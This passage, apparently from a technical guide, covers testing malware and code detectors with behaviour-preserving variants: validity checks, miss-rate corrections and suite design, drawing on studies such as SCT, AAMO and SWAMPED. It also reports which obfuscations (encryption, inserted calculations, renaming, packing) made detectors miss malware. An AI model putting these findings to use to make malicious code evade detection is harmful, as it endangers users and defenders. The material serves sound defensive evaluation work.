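for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = a[i];
```

The rule turns it into

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = a[i];
```

Now `i` exists only in the first loop. A parser accepts the new version because it checks only grammar, but a compiler rejects it because the second loop uses an undeclared variable. If the program also had a global variable called `i`, the compiler would accept the code, and the second loop would overwrite the global value. Many collections of vulnerable code contain single functions without the rest of the program, so testers often cannot compile them.

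A program whose behaviour has changed usually still compiles. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six language models simplify or speed up Python programs and told them to return the original if no safe change was possible. They discarded 830 of the 4,368 results that would not compile or took too long to run. They found that 933 of the remaining 3,538 (26%) gave a different output from the original on at least one input. The share ranged from 19% for the best model to 35% for the worst.

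### Running both versions on the same inputs

The usual way to find such differences is to run the original program's tests. In the same study, 202 of the 933 altered programs passed all of them and so went undetected. The share was about 22% both in a collection with three tests per program and in one with 21. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the extra tests mostly repeated the same paths through the code, though the programs in the second collection were also more complex.

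They caught these cases by differential fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs and the tester compares the two versions' outputs on each. They used 2,000 inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program, and rejected a rewrite after one mismatch. By the formula in the previous section, if two versions agreed on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, the tester could be 95% confident that they differ on at most 0.3% of such inputs.

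Fuzzing also requires a description of valid inputs, such as the type of each argument and how the arguments must relate to one another. For these programs, a language model proposed the requirements and people checked them. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool that automates much of the process, grew out of three studies in which setting up the fuzzing took substantial manual work. Zhu and colleagues fuzzed whole transformed repositories, so the method is not limited to small exercises.

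Restricting a fuzzer to legitimate inputs is risky when the seed is a vulnerable program, because often only illegitimate inputs set off the flaw. A fuzzer that generated only plain file names would find no difference between the two versions of `read_page` in the previous section. The tester should therefore run both versions on a known trigger, an input that sets off the flaw. Given the name `../notes.txt`, the original opens a file outside the folder and the tidied version does not, so the variant has lost the flaw. If the seed is a repaired program labelled "harmless", the trigger must not set off the flaw in either version.

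*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a similar check for ordinary bugs. The researchers compile each rewritten program, run the available tests and keep the program only if it fails the same tests as the original. The tests that the original passes are as important as those it fails, because only they would expose a variant that crashes on startup and so fails every test. Mahmud and colleagues also run both kinds of test on every variant before using it.

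Replaying a trigger can also reject a variant that is still vulnerable, because the rewriting may have changed the input needed to reach the flaw. The tester must then find a new trigger or drop the variant.

The check has to match the tester's chosen standard of preservation. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) calls a variant valid if its vulnerability-relevant behaviour is unchanged. To validate a transformation rule, however, the researchers apply it to ordinary programs and compare their outputs before and after. If the outputs match, they use the rule on other seeds. This comparison can expose a bad rule, but it does not establish that a variant of a given seed still contains the seed's flaw.

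### Comparing sandbox traces

Malware comes without a test suite, and most of its behaviour produces no printed output. So testers run the seed and the variant in a sandbox and compare their traces, the records of which system functions each program called. This comparison is only meaningful if the seed does something in the sandbox, since otherwise any variant that does nothing will match it.

*Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), which the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) first adopted in 2008, tells testers to verify that each sample acted maliciously in the test environment. AMTSO recommends using real machines because many malicious programs suppress their behaviour when they detect a virtual one. Other programs need internet access, so a tester can either allow web traffic and block the rest, or simulate the internet with fake replies. At a minimum, the logs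 should cover the program's actions, its changes to files and system settings, and its network activity.

*DroidBreaker* (2026) describes a three-stage test for Android apps:

1. The tester lists the security-relevant Android functions that the original app uses, such as those for storage and networking.
2. Software installs the original and the variant on a real phone, works through their screens in the same systematic order, and records error logs and calls to the listed functions.
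3. The tester rejects the variant if its log contains a fatal error, if inserted code that should never run has run, or if a listed function that the original called is missing from the variant's trace.

Most earlier studies checked only that an app installs, or that it starts without crashing. Neither check reveals much about malicious code that works in the background. The researchers applied increasingly strict checks to apps from their own tool and from two older ones, ADE and the program that Pierazzi and colleagues had used. The latter needed two repairs before its apps would run.

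| Source of the apps | Installed | Ran without errors | Passed the trace comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| *DroidBreaker* | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(The paper gives 32 in one place and 38 in another for the twice-repaired program.) A tester who had only installed the apps would have accepted all of them. The apps in the second row failed at startup because of a technical error in the added files, even though Pierazzi and colleagues had chosen additions that should have left the original code undisturbed.

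Two of the four apps that failed in *DroidBreaker* also broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them unchanged. Every test should include this control because it separates damage by the transformation from damage by the packaging tools. The two apps are invalid variants whichever caused the damage. For the other two, the recording software could not reconstruct the trace, so their results are better described as unknown than as failures.

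### Why one run of each version is not enough

The Android test ran each version once. If a call is missing from the variant's trace, the rewriting may have removed it, or the original may sometimes omit it too. *Tarallo* lists several reasons why the same malware behaves differently from one run to the next:

- The available memory, the state of the network and other running programs all differ between runs.
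- The operating system may schedule parallel tasks in a different order.
- Some malware makes random choices or lies dormant for a while, partly to frustrate analysis.

The behaviour of harmless programs also varies, but apparently less than that of malware. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), a detector's scores for related samples varied across users' machines by an average of 9.9% for malware and 5.6% for harmless programs. Scores measure behaviour only indirectly, but the gap suggests that a tolerance based on malware's variation would be too loose for harmless seeds.

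*Tarallo* accounts for variation between runs by running the original and the variant five times each. Every call that appears with the same parameters in all of the original's non-empty traces must also appear in at least one of the variant's traces. By this test, 89% of the variants kept their behaviour. The paper calls this figure a lower bound because chance differences may account for some of the failures.

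The rule can also pass a variant that doesn't work. For example, a backup program might call `open`, `read` and `write` in every run, while its variant calls `open` and `read` in one run and `open` and `write` in another. The variant passes, although it never completed a backup. Extra runs make passing easier, because each run of the original can only shorten the list of required calls, and each run of the variant can only add to the calls that match it. The true share of working variants could therefore be above or below 89%.

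*PhantomCall* (2026) compares whole sequences of calls and uses the original's own variation to decide how much difference to tolerate. The distance between two traces x and y is

dist(x, y) = Lev(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

where Lev(x, y) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and |x| is the number of calls in x. If one trace is `open, read, write, close` and the other is `open, read, close`, one deletion is enough and the distance is 1/4.

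The researchers ran each original twice and each variant once. For each group of up to 300 programs, they calculated the distance between the two runs of every original and used the 99.5th percentile of these distances as the tolerance. A variant passed if its distance from the first run of its original was below the tolerance. They used only programs whose original made at least 20 calls in both runs, because a few chance differences would dominate a shorter trace.

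Of 1,706 variants, 147 (8.6%) failed. In 64 cases the distance was too large. If the rewriting had changed nothing, about nine variants (0.5%) should have failed this way by chance, so ordinary variation explains few of the 64. The other 83 made fewer than 20 calls. These failures are weaker evidence that the rewriting changed the variants' behaviour, because the researchers had selected originals with two long traces, and some of those originals might also have produced a short trace if run a third time, which the researchers did not do.

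In the tests involving two of the study's three detectors, 54 variants failed because of excessive distances. Of these, 52 carried extra data at the end of the file, which the rewriting had moved. Nearly all of these programs import the functions that let a program read its own file, so the variants probably failed because they looked for the data in its old position. If so, they are more examples of the self-inspecting programs described in the previous section.

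The one or two most erratic programs in 300 determine the tolerance for the whole group, so a normally steady program could change a good deal and still pass. With more runs per seed, a tester could set a tolerance for each program. The distance also gives every call the same weight, so a variant that lost the one call that did the damage, in a trace of 1,000, would be at a distance of only 0.001. A tester who knows which calls justify the label should separately require that the variant still makes them.

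### Manual audit

A person who reads the seed and the variant side by side can judge whether a difference matters for the label, which none of the automatic comparisons settles. A manual audit is therefore the natural way to decide doubtful cases. Cao and colleagues, for example, used one to confirm that rewritten JavaScript packages still contained their flaws.

Audits are slow, so they usually cover few variants. Hort and colleagues read up to 20 functions per transformation rule and stopped early if they found an error. This can expose a rule that often goes wrong, but a rule that breaks one function in 20 would still have a 36% chance of passing, and one that breaks one in 100 would pass 82% of the time. For each of the 16 rules that passed, 20 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. The other 23 rules each failed on at least one function, so the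 study shows how many rules are faulty but not how many variants are.

The auditor should not know whether the detector flagged the variant, because someone who has just seen a surprising miss may look harder for a reason to excuse the miss.

### What invalid variants do to a score

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 variants of malicious seeds and the detector misses 200 of them, for an apparent miss rate of 20%. A validity check then finds that 86 of the 1,000 are invalid, which leaves 914. If k of the invalid variants were among the misses, the corrected rate is

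miss rate = (200 − k) / 914

If all 86 invalid variants were among the misses, the miss rate is 114/914, or 12.5%. If none were, it is 200/914, or 21.9%. Invalid variants can therefore make the detector look much worse than it is or slightly better, and a reader who knows only that there were 86 cannot tell which has happened.

The range is lopsided because an invalid variant distorts the miss rate more when it is among the misses. Removing one invalid miss lowers the rate from 200/1,000 to 199/999, or by 0.08 percentage points, while removing one invalid detection raises it to 200/999, or by 0.02 points. The ratio of the first effect to the second is (1 − m)/m, where m is the miss rate, so at 20% an undiscovered invalid miss distorts the rate four times as much as an undiscovered invalid detection.

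A broken program may have lost the features that a detector looks for, in which case invalid variants will tend to be among the misses. The misses therefore need to be checked for validity at least as carefully as the detections. When a detector misses more than half the variants, the detections need equal care.

Checking only the misses makes the miss rate too low if any of the detections are also invalid. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 1,000 variants, and 30 of those misses are invalid. Removing only those 30 gives a miss rate of 170/970, or 17.5%. The tester can correct this by checking a random sample of the detections. If 14 of 200 sampled detections are invalid, the tester can expect about 56 invalid ones among all 800. Removing all 86 invalid variants gives an estimated miss rate of 170/914, or 18.6%.

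The 8.6% in *PhantomCall* is a rate among misses, because the study drew all 1,706 variants from those the detectors had failed to flag. It cannot be used as the invalid share of a whole suite. *DroidBreaker* corrects for broken apps differently, multiplying the share of undetected apps by the share that passed the functionality test. This removes broken apps from the misses but leaves them in the total, as though the detector had caught them. With the numbers above, the result would be 170/1,000, or 17%. That figure reasonably estimates how often an attempt yields a working, undetected program, but it is not the miss rate on valid variants.

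Readers can make these corrections only if the tester publishes the failures of the check. The tester should report at least how many variants were checked, rejected and left undecided, with separate counts for misses and detections, and ideally break these numbers down by transformation and cause. In *PhantomCall*, the failure rate ranged from 3% to 14% depending on the detector and its threshold, so applying the overall 8.6% to every result would have overcorrected some miss rates and undercorrected others.

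## Choosing and generating the transformations in a suite

Even a short program has more behaviour-preserving variants than anyone could test, so a suite can include only some of them. The tester chooses the seeds, the transformations, how to combine them and how heavily to apply them, and each choice can change the score.

*Testing Android Malware Detectors Against Code Obfuscation* (2017) proposed a standard procedure for choosing the transformations in a suite. It reviewed three earlier suites for Android antivirus apps. ADAM applied each transformation alone. DroidChameleon combined them, but it was tried on only a handful of malware samples and published with too little detail for others to repeat the work. The third relied on a commercial obfuscation tool whose code outsiders could not inspect.

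The proposed alternative is AAMO, an open-source tool with 17 transformations. It applies them class by class in a fixed order, each on top of the ones before. The researchers ran it on 1,260 malware samples from 2010 and 2011, then scanned the transformed samples with six free antivirus apps, all updated on 27 January 2014.

| Transformations applied so far | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.60% |
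| Repackaging and rebuilding the app | 78.79% |
| Plus simple control-flow changes | 77.59% |
| Plus advanced control-flow changes | 65.05% |
| Plus renaming in the code | 39.34% |
| Plus renaming of resources, such as images | 21.11% |
| Plus encryption | 0% |

A cumulative chain like this needs few tests, but each row combines the effect of the newest class with the effects of all the earlier ones. Detection fell by 26 points at the code-renaming step, but the table doesn't show whether renaming alone would have caused the same drop. To find out, the researchers reran the test with only the transformation at which detection had dropped, then added the earlier ones back one at a time until a similar drop occurred. Detection can also fall so far early in a chain that later steps have little left to reduce. One product fell from 98% to 20% at the first step and didn't change over the next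 three, so we can learn little from those steps about how it would have handled the same changes on their own.

### Which seeds

AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) advises testers to prefer variety to volume. It says that adding similar samples to reach a target number has little value, and that owners of larger collections usually check them less well. It also considers a few dozen samples too few for almost any test. In a variant suite, these warnings apply to the seeds, because even a thousand variants of one program only show how a detector treats that program.

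It is easy to overlook that a large test set may consist mostly of variants of the same few programs. For *When Does Wasm Malware Detection Fail?*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) needed malicious seeds in WebAssembly, a format for compiled code that runs in a web browser. They found a published test set of 1,503 files, but its creators had generated it by automatically mutating a small number of programs. The researchers traced the files back to their source and were left with 31 malicious originals.

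AMTSO recommends fresh samples because old malware may no longer be in circulation. Variant tests, however, favour older samples, because a miss on a variant is only informative if the detector flags the seed. The Android researchers chose samples more than two years old so that every vendor would have had time to add signatures. For one group of seeds, Kim and colleagues kept only those that all three detectors they planned to test already flagged. This allows a clean comparison between the detectors but restricts it to malware that all three recognise. A tester can instead include newer seeds and score each detector only on those it flags in their original form.

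Agreement among scanners is a poor way to confirm that a seed is malicious and works. AMTSO points out that scanners sometimes flag broken files and sometimes copy each other's mistakes, and that the method favours any product that helps pick the samples it is later tested on. For harmless seeds, AMTSO advises testers to use widely installed programs and avoid obscure borderline software, which vendors disagree about.

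### Which transformations

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* uses SCT (Systematic Code Transformation), a framework with a more systematic design than AAMO's. Clone detection is a software-maintenance task, but the design would work equally well for testing a security detector that reads source code.

SCT has 51 transformations, which its authors sort by level, target and edit type. The level is the scale of the change: 9 transformations work on single words, 20 on statements and 22 on control structures. The target is the kind of element that changes, which can be an identifier, a constant, an expression, a declaration, an ordinary statement, a conditional or a loop. The edit type describes what happens to it:

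| Edit type | Transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering: the same parts change places | 4 | `a + b` becomes `b + a` |
| Redundancy: parts with no effect appear or disappear | 12 | `5` becomes `5 + 0` |
| Replacement: any other rewrite | 35 | `a < b` becomes `b > a` |

Transformations with the same target and edit type form a family. Seven targets and three edit types allow 21 families, of which 17 have at least one member. A single name, for instance, has no parts to reorder, so that family is empty. Sorting a suite into families shows what it leaves out. The Android suite built on a commercial tool had ten techniques, but as far as the 2017 reviewers could tell, they included none of the common control-flow changes. SCT has no transformations that change a function's interface, restructure code across several functions, substitute one library call for another, or use a different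 algorithm for the same job.

The researchers tested 14 clone detectors on pairs of programs, always rewriting the second program of the pair. The pairs came from three collections: BigCloneBench (Java methods from software projects), Google Code Jam (Java solutions to contest problems) and OJClone (C solutions to programming exercises). They scored each detector by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of clone pairs it recognises, FP the number of unrelated pairs it wrongly accepts as clones, and FN the number of clone pairs it misses. A detector without errors scores 100%.

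The loss in detection performance depended heavily on the type of edit. On the Code Jam programs, the model CodeBERT lost 74 points of F1 when the researchers applied all the redundancy transformations, 29 points under replacement and 0.1 points under reordering. Reordering had changed 90% of the programs, so a lack of places to apply it does not explain the small effect. No detector lost more than 2.1 points to reordering on any collection, and a suite made up only of reordering would have made them all look robust. However, SCT's reordering is mild, as it swaps neighbouring elements and adds no jumps, unlike the reordering that defeated scanners in 2004.

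The most damaging target to transform varied between detectors. On the Code Jam programs it was constants for the model Mamba, ordinary statements for CC2Vec and loops for CodeBERT, although all three process code as a sequence of tokens. A tester therefore can't safely leave out a family of transformations just because it had little effect on a similar detector.

### Single changes or combinations

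A single transformation makes a miss easy to explain, but programs often contain nothing for it to change. For example, a rule that converts `switch` statements does nothing to a program that has none. SCT therefore also has two standard combinations. LIGHT11 uses 11 transformations that together cover every level, target and edit type. ALL51 uses every transformation and changed 94% to 99.7% of the programs, depending on the collection.

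A detector can look robust under one combination and weak under the other. On the Code Jam programs, the language model GPT-OSS-20B lost an average of 2.24 points under LIGHT11 and 27.18 under ALL51. But Toma, a classifier that compares tokens, lost most of its score on BigCloneBench under LIGHT11 alone.

Combining transformations requires an order, because some of them undo others. One SCT rule turns `5` into `5 + 0`, and another turns `5 + 0` into `5`. If the insertion came first, the removal would cancel it, and the tester would count two edits in an unchanged program. SCT works through seven phases: deletion, contraction, rearrangement, structural conversion, expansion, renaming and insertion. It also has safeguards against cancellation and runaway growth:

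- The tool records where each edit took place and skips any later edit that would reverse it there.
- It rejects an edit that would return the whole program to an earlier state.
- During the insertion phase it uses only places that existed when the phase began, so inserted code doesn't attract further insertions.

Because the tool deletes first, removing a branch that never runs also removes every place inside it where a later rule could have applied. A different order would produce different variants, so a tester should publish the order along with the list of transformations.

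### How much of each

Some transformations can be repeated indefinitely, such as inserting declarations that the program never uses. The SCT researchers applied eight of this kind for four rounds each, making one edit per round at every eligible place. On the Code Jam programs, the median detector lost 1.93 points after one round of inserting declarations and 27.05 after four. When the edits inserted small calculations with no effect, it lost about 25 points in each of the first two rounds and about ten in each of the next two. A suite with only a light level would have almost missed the effect of the declarations, and testing only at a heavy level would have hidden how early the calculations lowered the score. Three or four levels, starting low, are enough to tell such patterns apart.

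A round makes more edits in a long program than in a short one, because a long program has more eligible places. The tester should therefore report the number of edits and the growth in size as well as the number of rounds. Two transformations that match on these measures can still cause different losses. By the fourth round, inserting calculations and inserting branches that never run had each made about 118 edits per program and lengthened the code to about 4.35 times the original, but the median loss was 70 points for the calculations and 48 for the branches.

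Heavy insertion can also cause errors by making a program longer. CodeBERT, for example, accepts only a limited number of tokens, so inserted code can push the original code past the limit. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* compared clones that rewriting had pushed over the estimated limit with others that had grown by a similar proportion but stayed within it. On the Code Jam programs, CodeBERT's classification changed from right to wrong for 15.8% of the clones over the limit and 8.8% of those within it. Such changes were more common over the limit for all three models and all three collections. Truncation therefore explains some of the errors, but not those on programs that still fit.

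To separate the form of a rewrite from its amount, the researchers also compared alternative constructions. Take this loop in C:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
```

A tool can convert it to a `while` loop:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) { sum += a[i]; i++; }
```

or to a `do` loop, with a check in front so that the body doesn't run when `n` is 0:

```c
i = 0;
if (i < n) do { sum += a[i]; i++; } while (i < n);
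```

The researchers applied both conversions at the same places with the same number of edits. On the Code Jam programs, CodeBERT lost 0.90 points with `while` and 1.06 with `do`, but the two conversions caused it to misjudge different sets of pairs. The overlap between the two sets of new errors, measured as the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.38. If each conversion had caused 100 new errors, only about 55 would have been common to both. The detector ASTNN, which compares syntax trees, lost 69.79 points with either conversion and made exactly the same new errors. A tester can't know in advance whether two constructions will cause the same errors, so a family needs more than one construction where the language offers a choice.

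### Random choices and records

Most tools choose names, values or places at random, so the tester has to record the random seed if others are to regenerate the same variants. This seed is the number that starts the random generator and is unrelated to the seed programs. One run may not be enough to measure a small loss. The SCT researchers generated the variants up to three times with different random seeds, and for the trained detectors the standard deviation of the loss never exceeded 2.80 points. That is negligible for a loss of 70 points but not for a small one. On BigCloneBench, GPT-OSS-20B gained 0.31 points in one run but lost an average of 1.58 points over all three.

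SCT logs every accepted edit and the length of the code after each round. A complete log would also identify the seed program, the tool version, the settings and the result of the validity check. It should also list the programs that a transformation left unchanged, because counting them makes the measured effect smaller. For example, CodeBERT lost 46.77 points on all the OJClone pairs but 49.18 on those whose code had changed.

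SCT generates its variants without consulting any detector, so the same variants can serve for all of them. (Variants made with knowledge of the detector are the subject of the next section.)

### How natural the result must look

No programmer would write the loop condition `((i) - 0) < ((T) * 1)`, which SCT produced from `i < T`. Such unnatural code doesn't matter in a malware suite, for the reasons given in the section on preserved behaviour. But a detector of accidental flaws in ordinary projects will mostly be run on code that people wrote to be read, so a suite of contrived variants could make it look less reliable than it is in practice.

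The sensible course is to include both kinds and report them separately. Renaming is the obvious natural change, provided that the names themselves are plausible. SCT renamed `numCases` to `lie` and `caseNum` to `nPeeks` in one program, along with 13 other identifiers, and CodeBERT then rejected all 21 clone pairs containing that program, having previously recognised every one. The names are real words or close to it, but they mislead a reader about what the variables hold, so this is not quite the renaming that a colleague would do. SCT's authors do not claim that their transformations occur in the proportions found in real code. (Transformations taken from real commits come closer, and the section on language models describes them.)

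### What the SCT suite found

Ten of the 14 detectors were models or classifiers trained for the task. Their original F1 was above 90% in 25 combinations of detector and collection, and ALL51 lowered the score by at least 10 points in 21 of these. On the Code Jam programs, CodeBERT fell from 94.06% to 19.89%, and DSFM, another detector that compares syntax trees, fell further, from 97.31% to 7.57%.

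The evidence that the variants were valid is stronger for some collections than for others. The researchers compared outputs only for Code Jam and OJClone, and found no differences on any of the inputs they ran. The BigCloneBench methods cannot run outside their original projects, so the researchers checked only that those variants still parsed. The losses on BigCloneBench can therefore be trusted only if the rules are correct, and Hort and colleagues found faults in more than half of the published rules they examined.

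The other four detectors were language models that received the two programs with a written question. On the Code Jam programs, they still recognised 40% to 86% of the clones after ALL51, compared with 1% to 43% for the trained detectors. Their F1 scores are not directly comparable with those of the trained detectors, because a larger share of clones in the test pairs raises F1. The error rates in the paper imply that this share was half for the language models and about a fifth for the trained detectors.

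### Could a different threshold recover the loss?

A clone detector's F1 can fall even if it still scores every clone pair above every unrelated pair. Suppose two clone pairs score 0.9 and 0.8, two unrelated pairs score 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If rewriting the code lowers the clone pairs to 0.45 and 0.4 and the unrelated pairs to 0.15 and 0.1, the detector misses both clones, but a threshold of 0.3 would classify all four pairs correctly. If the clone pairs instead fall to 0.3 and 0.1 while the unrelated pairs score 0.4 and 0.2, no threshold can separate them.

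The SCT researchers used two measures to distinguish these cases. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen clone pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. It does not depend on the threshold, and it is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for guessing. The oracle F1 is the highest F1 any threshold could give on the rewritten pairs. Finding that threshold requires the correct answers, so the oracle F1 is an upper limit on what adjusting the threshold could achieve.

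On the Code Jam programs, eight trained detectors gave usable scores, and seven of them lost almost all ability to rank clones above non-clones. Their AUC fell from at least 95.88% to between 36.56% and 57.27%. The best possible threshold raised CodeBERT's F1 from 19.89% to 32.69%, and none of the seven got above 35.04%. For most of them, the best threshold was therefore about as useful as calling every pair a clone, which would give an F1 of roughly 33% because about a fifth of the pairs were clones.

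A high AUC doesn't guarantee that changing the threshold will restore F1. On OJClone, ASTNN kept an AUC of 98.14%, but its F1 fell from 97.21% to 73.75%, and the best threshold raised it only to 76.91%. Clones make up only about 7% of the pairs there, judging by the paper's error rates, so even if a small share of unrelated pairs score high, the false positives can be numerous relative to the clones. The same problem would arise when malware is rare among the files a detector scans, as it often is.

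The prompted model Jev is the best example of a loss that changing the threshold can partly recover. Its F1 on the Code Jam programs fell from 99.75% to 91.44%, and the best threshold would have raised it to 95.50%. Before changing a security detector's threshold in this way, the tester would have to measure how many more ordinary harmless files the detector would flag.

### SWAMPED, a suite for malware

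Kim and colleagues built a comparable suite for malicious WebAssembly programs, called SWAMPED. The seeds were 43 cryptojackers, which use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency without permission, and the 31 other malicious programs mentioned above. The researchers applied each of 22 transformations on its own, at ten intensities from 10% to 100% of the eligible places, and repeated each setting three times. This gives 74 × 22 × 10 × 3 = 48,840 variants.

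Ten of the transformations change parts of the file outside the program code, such as stored data or the list of imported functions. The other 12 insert instructions that have no effect or replace existing instructions with equivalent ones. The cryptojackers were used to test the first three detectors in the table, and the other seeds were used to test the last three.

| Detector and method | Changes outside the code | Inserted instructions | Replaced instructions or constants |
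|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper: counts cryptographic instructions | No effect | Only bitwise operations had an effect | Very sensitive where the counted instructions changed |
| MinerRay: analyses the meaning of the code | No effect | Several kinds hid 30 to 36 of 43 seeds | Several kinds hid 74% to 95% of seeds |
| Minos: treats the file as an image | Sensitive to changes in functions and data | Unused calculations hid every seed | Sensitive to some kinds |
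| WasmGuard: neural network trained on altered files | Robust | Unused calculations hid every seed | Sensitive to some kinds |
| MalConv: neural network that reads bytes | Added function signatures hid 15 of 31 seeds | Sensitive to unused calculations | Not sensitive to replaced instructions |
| AvastNet: deeper network that reads bytes | Encrypted data hid every seed | Unused calculations hid every seed | Not sensitive to replaced instructions |

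The results largely follow from what each detector measures. MineSweeper and MinerRay examine only the code of functions, so changes elsewhere in the file cannot affect them, but they depend heavily on finding particular instructions. MalConv and AvastNet had almost the same accuracy on ordinary files (99.87% and 99.93%) but reacted differently to several transformations. They may have seemed robust to replaced instructions only because those transformations changed less than 7% of the file on average. By contrast, insertion at the highest intensity added tens of thousands of instructions.

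The scoring rule also affects the counts. The researchers counted a seed as hidden only if the verdict changed to "benign", and for the four neural networks they also required at least 80% confidence. A variant that a network classified as benign with 70% confidence did not count, although an ordinary user would have received no warning. The table may therefore understate these four networks' misses.

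Kim and colleagues designed every transformation to preserve behaviour and ran the variants to measure their speed, but they don't report comparing the variants' outputs with those of the seeds. This comparison would have been worthwhile, because the paper gives an incorrect identity for one transformation. The identity is x ⊕ y = 2 · (x|y) · y − x, where ⊕ is exclusive or and | is or. If x and y are both 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The correct identity is x ⊕ y = 2 · (x|y) − x − y. This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the tool, and running a seed and its variant on a few inputs would show which it is.

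The researchers retrained MalConv on 1,000 variants with inserted calculations. It became better at detecting such variants but worse at detecting those with replaced shift instructions. A developer who trains on some families should therefore keep others back for testing. The researchers also tried two kinds of insertion on VetEOS, a tool that finds vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). At an intensity of 10%, VetEOS no longer detected any of the 24 vulnerable examples supplied with it.

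### Transforming harmless inputs too

SWAMPED tests detectors only on malicious variants, so a detector that flagged every file with signs of rewriting would get a perfect score. It would be useless in practice because legitimate developers also rewrite, compress and protect their programs. Testing on unmodified harmless programs would not reveal this flaw, so the tester has to apply the same transformations to harmless seeds and compare the false-positive rate before and after.

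The classic example is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. Malware writers use it to hide their code, and software companies use it to prevent copying. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues examined three years of files from a security vendor and found packing in about 75% of the malicious files and, at its peak, in half of the harmless ones.

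A classifier was trained on 3,956 packed malicious files and 3,956 unpacked harmless ones. On new files of the same two kinds, it missed 3.82% of the malicious files and flagged 2.64% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 23.40% of 12,647 packed harmless files. It had partly learned to detect packing, and no test on malicious files could have revealed this.

In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used four packers for the harmless training files and five others for the malicious ones, then swapped the two groups for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they had divided the packers, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. The classifier had learned which packers went with which label and almost nothing else that was still useful after the swap.

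Commercial products had a similar weakness. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with a packer that legitimate companies use and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten products flagged 564 of them. This suite of harmless variants tested the products without using any malware.

Adding packed harmless files to the training data reduced false positives on packed files, but not reliably for packers missing from that data. With nine packers, the false-positive rate on packed files fell from 99.76% to 16.03% as the packed share of the harmless training files rose from 0% to 100%. When the researchers left each packer in turn out of the training data and tested on it, the rate for the worst packer was 83.06%. Harmless variants should therefore include some transformations that the developer is unlikely to have trained on.

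Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, examined what such classifiers learn instead. They retrained a neural network on six mixtures of the 2020 data, each with a different share of packed harmless files, and used an explanation tool, TRUSTEE, to approximate each network with a small decision tree. With no packed harmless files, the most important feature was usually a short string left by a common compiler, which packing tends to erase from the malware. Once they added packed harmless files, the networks relied mainly on traces of digital certificates, which harmless programs carry more often. Mohammed and Zhang classed only 10% to 15% of the important features as related to malicious behaviour. They did not measure false positives on variants, and their data dates from 2017, but the study suggests that balancing one misleading signal can lead a classifier to rely on another.

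*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* provides more direct recent evidence, with unrelated pairs serving as the harmless inputs. After ALL51 was applied to BigCloneBench, ASTNN and a related detector, xASTNN, still recognised 99.8% of the clones, but they also classified about 98.6% of the unrelated pairs as clones. Their F1 stayed near 88.6% because roughly four-fifths of the pairs in that test are clones, so a detector that labelled every pair a clone would have scored the same. Their apparent robustness is therefore spurious, although they account for two of the only four high-scoring combinations that lost less than 10 points.

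The rewriting may not be the only cause. Both detectors process programs in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros, which can affect the result. When the researchers processed one pair at a time, F1 was only about 89% even on the original code. Whatever the cause, the problem is visible in the false-positive rate on rewritten pairs but not in the detection rate.

Harmless seeds need the same transformations at the same intensities as malicious ones, which can be hard to arrange. One packer in the 2020 study worked on 89% of the malicious files but only 31% of the harmless ones. The harmless programs it could pack may have been unusual in other ways, so the tester should compare the detector's false-positive rate on the packed versions with its rate on the originals, not with its rate on harmless files in general. Rewriting a signed program also makes its signature invalid, which a detector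 may reasonably treat as suspicious. The tester can avoid this problem by using unsigned seeds or by re-signing both the seed and the variant with the same certificate.

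## Fixed suites and tests that adapt to the detector

The tools in the previous section, such as SCT, generate variants without using any detector's output. A fixed suite of these variants estimates how often ordinary variation makes a detector miss something it would otherwise catch. An adaptive test uses information from the detector, such as its score or alert details, to search for a variant it misses. It measures whether a tester can find one within a stated budget. A detector can do well on one test and badly on the other.

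### An average and a minimum

Let V(m) be the set of all valid variants of a seed m, under whichever standard of preserved behaviour the tester has chosen. Write D(v) = 1 if the detector flags variant v and D(v) = 0 if it does not. A fixed suite estimates an average:

average detection of m = Σ P(v) · D(v), summed over all v in V(m)

Here P(v) is the probability that variant v turns up. An adaptive test concerns a minimum:

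worst-case detection of m = min D(v), over all v in V(m)

The minimum is 1 if the detector flags every valid variant and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a seed has a million equally likely variants and the detector misses exactly one. The average is 0.999999, but the minimum is 0. A suite of 300 variants drawn at random has a 0.03% chance of including the one the detector misses.

The average depends on P, which the tester has to choose. The minimum doesn't depend on P, but it is very sensitive to the boundary of V(m), because allowing one more transformation can change it from 1 to 0. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) studied a compromise in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, where they trained image classifiers to withstand most changes to an image rather than all of them. For a security detector, the corresponding requirement would be an average detection of at least 1 − ρ for every seed,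 where ρ is the small share of misses the tester will accept.

### What a search can establish

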